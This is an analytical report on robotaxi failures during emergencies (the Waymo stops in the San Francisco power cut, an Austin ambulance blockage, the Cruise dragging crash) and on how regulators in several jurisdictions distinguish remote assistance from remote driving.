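The safeguards suggested for school buses all keep a car still for longer. Aurora's description of fail-safe design also assumes that a vehicle without good advice can stop and wait without hurting anyone. Three incidents cast doubt on that assumption. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stationary Waymo cars blocked fire crews and an ambulance. In Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the path of another ambulance. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, pulled over after a crash while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

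### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote operator and waits for the answer before crossing. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators.

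*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments, sets out the city's position. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) includes text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

| Time | Event | Source |
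|---|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals fail | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level | Waymo |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car that has stopped an ambulance | SFMTA |
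| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana writes that "All locations are clear" | Mass Transit |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo added that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so not every stop happened at a dark signal.

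Some later accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, makes the same mistake in its summary of a public hearing. Each car stopped about twice on average.

The consequences were serious in a few places. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. During the fire that prompted the mayor's text, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline that afternoon and evening, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A city transit vehicle waited 41 minutes behind a stopped car.

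SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. It acknowledged that city records cannot fully separate the harm caused by the cars from the effects of the power cut. The city documented at least four cars that emergency workers had to move, while Waymo knew of two. The car at the substation was already in the way more than two hours before requests surged, so a backlog of requests may not explain that case.

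### Why the backlog grew

A company can staff its operations centre for average demand if its cars get into difficulty independently of one another. Suppose 70 operators each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. If requests arrive independently at an average of 105 a minute, the number in any one minute will usually be within about 10 or 20 of that average and will almost never reach 210.

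During a power cut, requests are no longer independent, because one failure causes hundreds of cars to send the same request. If 829 cars all sent requests within a minute, the operators would need about 4 minutes to answer them. With the usual 105 requests a minute still arriving from elsewhere, they would need about 8 minutes to clear the backlog. By then, many of the first cars would have reached another dark traffic signal and sent another request.

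Slower answers make this much worse. If operators need 40 seconds to assess a chaotic junction, the same 70 people can answer only 105 requests a minute. Ordinary demand would then keep them fully busy, so the backlog would never clear.

These figures are illustrative because fewer than 829 cars may have been driving at any one moment, and the count of 70 operators dates from February 2026. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the March hearing to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It also has not explained why requests surged at about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed. The sun sets at about that time in December, and the darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret.

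The power cut also weakened the measures that should have dealt with the backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that it disrupted mobile networks, although Waymo blames the number of requests rather than lost connections. Waymo also attributed the slow answers on its hotline to this surge in requests. Its own facilities had lost power. Dispatchers had little time to spend on hold because the city's emergency line received 3,978 calls, about 40 per cent more than on an average day. As with Aurora's backup steering, a shared cause can disable several safeguards at once.

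Some cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford University's law school, pointed out that a particular car may have to move before others can. An operator who answers each request separately could correctly tell a car to proceed while another car is still blocking it.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Each car followed a cautious rule that Waymo's engineers had chosen during early deployment, when the fleet was small enough for operators to keep up. The company had not replaced that rule by December.

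### What Waymo changed

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, promised updates that would tell the company's cars about regional outages and let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the end of January, Waymo could mark a whole district as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and had set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

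Marking a district is the most useful of these changes because one person's decision replaces hundreds of separate answers, but it also removes a check on the car. Waymo reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It did not say how many of those crossings an operator had confirmed, so outsiders cannot tell how well the cars manage without confirmation.

The change also applies only to power cuts, but Waymo cars have been stranded in San Francisco in two events that did not begin with a dark traffic light. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of them in the Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a storm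 in November left several cars stuck on flooded streets.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should demand proof that it can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads, start fires and overload mobile networks within minutes, so a separate software fix for each kind of emergency would be poor preparation.

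### An ambulance on Nueces Street

The Austin incident involved only one car. On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 near a bar on West Sixth Street. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. According to The Austin Chronicle, an ambulance service commander told city committees in April that a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after that call and blocked an ambulance. The ambulance took another route.

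A passenger had hailed the car. According to Waymo's account in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, the car began a U-turn because the road was blocked near the pick-up point. An ambulance appeared during the turn, and the car "briefly yielded". Stopping is often the right way to yield to an ambulance, but this car was sideways across the street, so it blocked the road.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video in which a police officer arrives about 30 seconds in and scans a QR code on the side of the car with his phone, which connects him to Waymo. He is able to get in about 30 seconds later. ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* adds that he can be heard telling the operator that the car has to move because of an active shooter. He needs nearly another minute to switch off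 the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage.

The officer therefore cleared the road about a minute and a half after he arrived. The Texas Tribune (2026) likewise reports that this took under two minutes. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes, but the video does not show when the car first stopped.

The head of the ambulance service said that the first crew reached the shooting within 57 seconds, that more than 20 of the service's units responded, and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient. The delay did little harm because an alternative route and an officer were close by. On a street with no other route, the car could have held up the ambulance until someone moved the car.

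Waymo's procedure worked about as well as such a procedure can, but it still took up a police officer's time during a mass shooting and depended on a Waymo employee being free to talk to him. Dispatchers who needed Waymo's help in San Francisco waited far longer.

Driverless cars have obstructed emergency crews for years. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by the cars that year, according to the city's slides, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo car that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

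### Cruise: a pull-over with a person underneath

In the Cruise crash, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the Cruise car then struck her too. According to Koopman in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the car misdiagnosed the type of crash. It alerted Cruise's remote operations centre but started to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath. Regulators later revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually closed its robotaxi service.

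After a minor collision, a cautious designer would normally have the car pull out of traffic. That was dangerous here because the car had not detected that someone was underneath it. The remote operators had no chance to prevent the dragging, so the crash is not an example of bad advice.

Koopman asks what would have happened if the Cruise car had waited for a remote operator's permission to move. In his hypothetical, the operator lets the car pull to the side of the road, then ignores visual and audible signs that it is dragging someone. The car shuts itself down 20 feet (6 metres) later. He asks how many people would consider that operator blameless. He argues that a person who decides whether a car may move after a crash is making a life-or-death decision, even if that person cannot steer the car.

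Whether the operator would be to blame depends on what they could have known. An alert would have told them about the crash, and a recording might have shown the woman fall in front of the car and not reappear. But a car's outward-facing cameras may not show the ground beneath it. An operator who checked the live video, saw a clear path to the kerb and approved the move might have made a reasonable mistake. Koopman's operator is easier to blame because he also ignores the signs of dragging.

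His hypothetical is still a good objection to the claim that operators only advise. The car would probably have accepted the approval, since it had already chosen to pull over on its own. Checking the route for obstacles would not have helped, because the woman was under the car, not in front of it.

After a collision that may involve a person, an operator should therefore not release the car until someone at the scene has looked underneath it, even if the cameras show no one there. Even the half-metre steps suggested earlier for moving a stuck car could injure a person trapped beneath it. This rule will sometimes leave a damaged car in traffic, where another vehicle may hit it, but anyone underneath is in more immediate danger.

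### Is a minimal risk condition safe?

J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition concerns only the risk of a crash, so a stopped car can meet it even while delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes.

The main criticism in *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) is that the concept assumes everyone else on the road can adapt to a stationary vehicle. The researchers, from two University of California campuses, collected 11 incidents from news reports, hearings and official documents. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In another, cars in Austin that had pulled over because of severe weather partly blocked a ramp.

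The collection shows that harmful stops happen but not how often, and Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that it is a small sample from inconsistent reports. It also mixes different problems. One incident involved a delivery robot, and two others were failures to stop, in which the vehicle drove through an emergency scene or away from the police. Their main text also differs from Koopman's account of the Cruise crash. It says that the car caused further harm by stopping suddenly with the pedestrian pinned under a tyre, although their table says that the car dragged her. The main text's version implies that the car should have moved, when it should have stayed where it was.

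The researchers propose that vehicles take instructions from people at the scene. A car would recognise a police officer's gestures, understand spoken commands such as "pull over at the curb", and use digital notices of roadworks. One gesture-recognition system they cite was right almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but it was tested under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Smoke or bad weather could make it less accurate. The researchers also want the car to estimate whether the person giving the order has authority, because otherwise anyone could wave it into a junction. Where the car remains unsure, they propose remote guidance or remote driving.

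Brettin and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, which poses no unreasonable risk. A vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without reaching a safe state. A system that cannot maintain a safe state after a fault is "fail-unsafe", even if it stops the vehicle gently.

Their proposal to tie remote operation to the vehicle's ability to stop safely by itself is mainly about lost connections, but it could also apply to waiting for an operator. A car would then begin a manoeuvre that might need an operator's answer only from a place where it could wait without blocking an emergency route. On an ordinary day, a car could often do this by stopping at the kerb before a difficult junction. In the gridlock of 20 December, there was often no free kerb to reach. Whether one car could pull over depended on how many others had already done so, which a rule that judges each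 vehicle separately would not take into account.

### Getting stationary cars out of the way

Hiring spare operators is the most obvious remedy, and Missy Cummings called for backup remote operations after the power cut. A company would need about 311 operators instead of 70 to answer 829 extra requests and the usual 105 within one minute, at 20 seconds each, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Waymo told the March hearing that it can add operators when demand rises, but did not say how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges. A smaller reserve would be worthwhile if it dealt first with cars blocking a junction or an emergency vehicle.

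Better on-board judgement reduces the number of requests for remote assistance, so it helps most when hundreds of cars face the same familiar problem and least in an unfamiliar emergency, when the car's assessment is probably at its worst.

Tools for emergency services can work even when the car's software cannot handle the situation, provided they don't depend on the same overloaded staff. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot reposition the car remotely, it may release control to them. Letting verified crews take control without a call would remove the hold time, but thieves could try to copy the method. The city's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, which would keep more cars away from fires. Waymo would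 not commit to this at the hearing.

In July 2026 San Francisco's mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The first of his four demands, as listed by Lautier in *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*, is that a company must be able to move a stuck car out of a traffic lane immediately. Low-speed relocation could do this in a case like Austin's. At 2 mph, a car covers 10 metres in about 11 seconds, far less time than the officer needed. Waymo's existing tool is only for fast roads, so the company would have to extend it to city streets and make the car stop for people around it. Tesla's collisions show that operators would sometimes hit something, but clearing an ambulance's path is worth the risk of a scrape at walking pace.

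Relocating each car also requires an available operator, and in a citywide emergency operators may already have hundreds of requests waiting. The company can reduce the number of requests by taking cars off the road early. On 20 December, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, while Waymo was still clearing its cars. If Waymo had begun parking them when its own facilities lost power at about 3 pm, it would have had two hours before the surge to find places where they would not block anyone.

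## Rules: how guidelines and laws separate advice from driving

San Francisco's mayor wants robotaxi companies to be able to move stuck cars out of traffic remotely. If Waymo did this, it would need to know whether the employee moving the car was a driver or an adviser, because California requires a state permit for remote drivers but not for advisers. Most guidelines and laws separate the two roles roughly as J3016 does, leaving the whole driving task to the automated driving system while a person advises it. They differ in what the adviser may do and in whether they treat the advice itself as a source of danger.

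### The industry's own guideline

The 2023 best practice from AVSC covers guidance, suggestions and recommendations that a person gives remotely "without direct control of the vehicle". The ADS decides how to carry out a suggestion. AutoVision News reports that the practice classes remote driving as safety-critical and remote assistance as non-safety-critical. Assistance is meant to spare the company the cost and delay of sending someone to a stuck vehicle.

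That classification makes sense when an operator fails to act. If the vehicle can wait safely, an operator who falls asleep causes a delay rather than a crash. It makes less sense when an operator gives a wrong answer, because the vehicle may act on that answer.

Developers helped to write the guideline. Koopman describes AVSC as an industry consortium, and according to SAE Update (2024), its members must agree unanimously before it publishes a best practice. Any member could therefore block a requirement that its own system would fail, such as a limit on delay. The guideline is good evidence of what the companies could all accept, but weak evidence of how strict a rule should be. AVSC's summary lists definitions, triggers for a request, useful kinds of data and suggestions for training, but no limit on delay.

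### Germany's Technical Supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a Technical Supervisor, a person who can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the driving system but does not have to watch the vehicle constantly.

If a driverless vehicle in Germany comes up behind a double-parked lorry and could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, the Act requires it to enter a minimal risk condition first. The vehicle then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. In other situations the vehicle cannot handle, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle carries out by itself.

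German law requires what American companies describe as a feature of their designs. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies, and if it would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. It must also enter this condition if the radio link fails. The vehicle can refuse only if it recognises the danger, so the duty would offer little protection against a false answer to a factual question.

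German law also requires the vehicle's keeper to buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor, so a person injured by the supervisor's mistake has an insurer to claim from.

### The European Union and France

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. According to the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), under the regulation the remote operator "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle", and the automated driving system keeps performing the driving task.

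The regulation calls for more evidence than AVSC's summary suggests. Test scenarios should include an absent operator and failures of the remote equipment. The approval authority also has to assess how the manufacturer analysed lost connections and "errors or misunderstandings of the remote operator". This assessment is closer to the wrong-advice test described earlier than anything in the other texts, although an authority could accept the manufacturer's analysis without ever sending a car bad advice. The vehicle must record its requests and the operator's inputs, so investigators of an event like the one in Austin would have both sides of the exchange.

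After a crash, the ADS may not resume normal operation until the vehicle has been confirmed to be in a safe state. A remote operator can confirm this, but the vehicle's own self-checks may be enough. This rule might not have helped the pedestrian under the Cruise car. A self-check could have missed her, and a manufacturer could argue that pulling over is a minimal risk manoeuvre and not normal operation.

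French law gives the operator a longer list of powers. Under a 2021 decree, the operator may switch the system on or off, instruct it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approve manoeuvres it proposes, and change its route or stops. The operator must be authorised and hold a driving licence for the vehicle's category. An August 2022 decree distinguishes the operator from a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures.

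In the same non-binding document, the ministry explains that an instruction, unlike a pure command, leaves the system to carry out the manoeuvre while keeping people safe. The system remains responsible for how it does so. The same applies when the operator approves a manoeuvre that the system proposed.

The ministry adds that an operator's action may prevail over the system's without the operator taking over the driving task. But a system could hardly stay responsible for safety if an operator could make it go when it had detected a reason to wait. The two statements are consistent if the operator's choice of manoeuvre prevails and the system decides whether it can make that manoeuvre safely now.

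France differs most clearly from AVSC on the safety argument. If a transport system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the ministry wants the safety demonstration (the French counterpart of a safety case) to cover that intervention. Even tasks outside the legal definition can be "safety tasks", and the staff who perform them need authorisation. A French company therefore could not leave an adviser out of its safety argument just because the adviser does not drive.

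### British and international definitions

In Britain, BSI rules out immediate safety-critical interventions but notes that remote assistance may support "trip continuation, safety and comfort". An adviser's work can therefore affect safety, as long as nobody relies on the adviser to react instantly. *Remote operation of CAVs*, a report from the British transport research organisation TRL, similarly divides the remote operator's role into assistance and control.

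Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. In the design considered earlier for a junction with a traffic officer, the operator holds down a key to keep renewing a very short permission. That operator would probably be monitoring the vehicle with that intention. The Act also provides for licensed companies to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge, and makes them responsible for detecting and dealing with problems.

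Countries have found it difficult to agree on terms. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance on a United Nations regulation. The existing text recorded that the working group had not reached consensus on definitions. The proposal would explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean that the ADS needs support for tactical functions while it performs the entire driving task. But J3016 counts tactical functions, such as planning a manoeuvre, as part of the driving task. The wording is consistent only if supporting a function is different from performing it, which critics dispute.

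*Automated vehicle safety reforms*, from Australia's National Transport Commission, follows J3016's definitions of remote assistance and remote driving. It adds that a car with no automated driving system can also be driven remotely.

### California's rules of April 2026

California approved new regulations for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV issues the state's permits for driverless testing and deployment.

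The California DMV first proposed requiring individual permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains why it dropped the permit for assistants. The department accepted commenters' argument that assistants are not responsible for the driving task or the fallback to a safe stop. It also said that individual permits would burden companies because staff often join and leave. After comments from the industry, the department rewrote its definitions of both jobs to match J3016.

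Remote drivers still need the permit. They must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that hurt or killed someone. A drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years also disqualifies them. Assistants need training, certification for each type of request, and a valid driving licence.

California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the rules, would require operators to hold a driving licence, but not necessarily an American one. That would not satisfy the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which wants operators to know American road rules. But a licence is a crude test of that knowledge. The office notes that all of Motional's operators hold US licences except for a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability. California's rule would exclude those few, who may know American road rules well, and could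 admit someone who had learned different rules abroad.

Assistants in California must also be able to immobilise a vehicle, let an emergency official move it if it has an override system, or make it move as the official directs. They can do this without becoming drivers. If an assistant tells the car to go to the kerb and the ADS chooses the path, the ADS is still driving. But if the assistant steers, the company needs someone with a remote driver's permit.

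The rules contain some precise time limits, but these protect emergency crews. A company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation, and direct its fleet away from an area within two minutes of an official warning. These provisions apply to vehicles under 10,001 pounds and took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, one emergency call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes.

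The January draft requires a company seeking a driverless permit to describe the link between car and operator, including its response times, its average and maximum latency, and the tests that show its operations are robust at those latencies. The company must also describe its backups and what the ADS can do if the link fails or deteriorates. Aurora and Tesla, which gave Markey no latency figure, would have to give the department one. The public may never see it, because the department says state law protects trade secrets in these submissions.

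### The federal position

There are no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Members of Congress have proposed or promised three bills that could affect it.

- **The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026.** FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) reported in January that Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell had released a discussion draft. It would override state restrictions on automated vehicles, require a new federal safety standard, and set up a national repository for reports of crashes and miles driven. Two earlier versions, from 2017 and 2021, did not become law.
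- **Markey's bill.** In April, Blasting News' *Veicoli autonomi, Markey denuncia 'grave mancanza di trasparenza'* (2026) reported that the senator was working on legislation to impose strict rules on the use of remote operators. He had also asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices.
- **The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act.** Representative Kevin Mullin had introduced this bill by late July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). It would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews, so it concerns blocked ambulances more than bad advice.

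The first bill could weaken oversight of remote assistance even if it never mentions the subject. If it overrides California's disclosure rules, no regulator would be entitled to the latency figures unless the new federal standard required their disclosure.

### Delay, refusal and lost connections

| Text | Delay | Refusing guidance | Lost connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSC guideline | No figure in its summary | The vehicle remains responsible for safety | Not mentioned in its summary |
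| German Road Traffic Act | No figure | The vehicle must refuse a dangerous manoeuvre | The vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No figure, but the vehicle logs requests and inputs | The authority assesses how the manufacturer analysed operator errors | The authority assesses how the manufacturer analysed it |
| French guidance | No figure | The system must keep people safe while following an instruction | Part of the safety demonstration if safety relies on the operator |
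| California's rules | Companies disclose average and maximum latency | The ADS performs the driving task | Companies describe their backups |

None of the provisions described here sets a maximum latency for remote advice in milliseconds, and none requires an operator's permission to expire.

The lack of a latency limit is the less serious omission, because such a limit would not include the operator's thinking time. California's latency figures also exclude that time. The department asks for response times, but only in a broad summary.

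A rule on when permissions expire would cover the whole delay. Regulators could let each company set its own time limit for each kind of permission, counted from when the camera captures the image. The company would have to declare these limits and show that its vehicles reject expired permissions. The EU's recorder would supply part of the evidence. If its entries are timestamped, an inspector could work out how long each answer took, but not how old the operator's image was.

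### Koopman's objection and the industry's case

Koopman thinks the law is based on the wrong question and proposes asking instead "whether the remote operator's decision can cause harm to road users". In his summary, which he admits is slightly simplified, the industry's position is that an operator without a steering wheel isn't driving, so the computer is responsible for safety.

His main example is a Waymo car that ran a red light in January 2024 after an operator gave it a wrong command. The operator had no steering wheel, but the mistake sent the car into cross traffic. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury.

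He also worries that nobody would be held responsible for such a mistake. He writes that Oklahoma law makes the automated driving system responsible for traffic violations. He imagines a sleepy teenager in another country who, after one day of cursory training, tells a car in Oklahoma that a light is green and a shape in the crossing is a shadow. The car kills a pedestrian. The teenager is not responsible, having only given advice, and the responsible party is a computer, which cannot pay damages or go to prison.

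Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, put the industry's case to a Senate committee in February 2026, saying that operators give guidance but "Waymo is always in charge of the dynamic driving task", according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Waymo also said that its operators need a car or van licence and undergo background checks and random drug tests. They are therefore quite different from the teenager Koopman describes, though he expects competition to push at least some companies towards the cheapest labour the law allows.

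Safety is a good reason to leave the ADS in charge. The ADS has live measurements of the road and can brake at once, while the operator sees a delayed picture and cannot brake. If the two shared responsibility for avoiding a cyclist, each might rely on the other to notice the cyclist.

Koopman would hold the manufacturer accountable for negligent driving whenever its system is engaged, and he counts it as the car's fault if it accepts bad advice from a remote operator. He advises against blaming operators, because that would make them what he calls a "moral crumple zone", people whose main function is to absorb blame when a machine goes wrong. He would still require operators to hold licences, work where the law can be enforced against them and keep a record of every exchange.

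He rejects the inference from "the system is responsible" to "the operator has no role in safety". A company could consistently say that its ADS drives and that it will pay for any harm the ADS causes by acting on what an operator tells it. The company would then have a financial reason to train operators well and to build cars that catch their mistakes.

Taken literally, though, the harm test covers too many people. A dispatcher who sends a car towards a flooded street or a mechanic who leaves a wheel loose can hurt someone, but neither is driving. The test helps decide whose work needs safety controls, but a legal system also has to determine who the driver is, and the test cannot do that.

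### Three decisions under both tests

| Operator's decision | Is there a steering wheel? | Can it hurt someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a light or a school bus | No | Yes, and the car may be unable to check the answer |
| Approving a lane crossing | No | Yes, but the car can check for traffic it detects |
| Moving a stopped car at 2 mph | No, though the operator chooses when it moves and at what angle | Yes, if someone is beside or under it |

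All three operators count as advisers under the steering-wheel test. Under the harm test, they all need safety controls, but for different reasons, so the precautions must differ too.

For a question of fact, as in the Austin school-bus case, the most important safeguards are a second opinion and a car that stays stopped when there is reason to doubt the answer.

A lane crossing divides the judgement between the operator and the ADS. Suppose the pass takes 8 seconds and oncoming cars travel at 45 mph. An oncoming car covers about 160 metres in that time, so the vehicle needs a clear view of at least that much empty road. If a bend hides everything beyond 100 metres, its sensors can't detect a car in the last 60. The operator might approve the crossing assuming that the ADS will check the distance, while the ADS checks only for vehicles it can detect. German law requires both not to endanger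 anyone, but a company still has to specify which of them judges whether the view is long enough.

The 2 mph manoeuvre, for which Waymo has built a tool, is the hardest to classify as advice or driving. The specialist has no steering wheel, but J3016 and California define remote driving as performing even part of the driving task in real time, and both include steering and acceleration in that task. The French ministry describes a similar practice, "lending a hand", in which a person helps a stopped vehicle over a limited distance at limited speed, but it does not use that label to decide whether the person is driving. The EU regulation allows someone to drive a vehicle by remote control after a minimal risk manoeuvre only if they stand within 10 metres and keep it in direct sight, which a specialist in another state could not do.

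A car at 25 mph has about 156 times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph, so the decision that most resembles driving may be the least dangerous of the three, except when someone is trapped underneath the car. If California classed the specialist as a remote driver, the specialist would need a permit and a clean driving record, while the operator who tells a car whether a school bus has its signals on would need neither.
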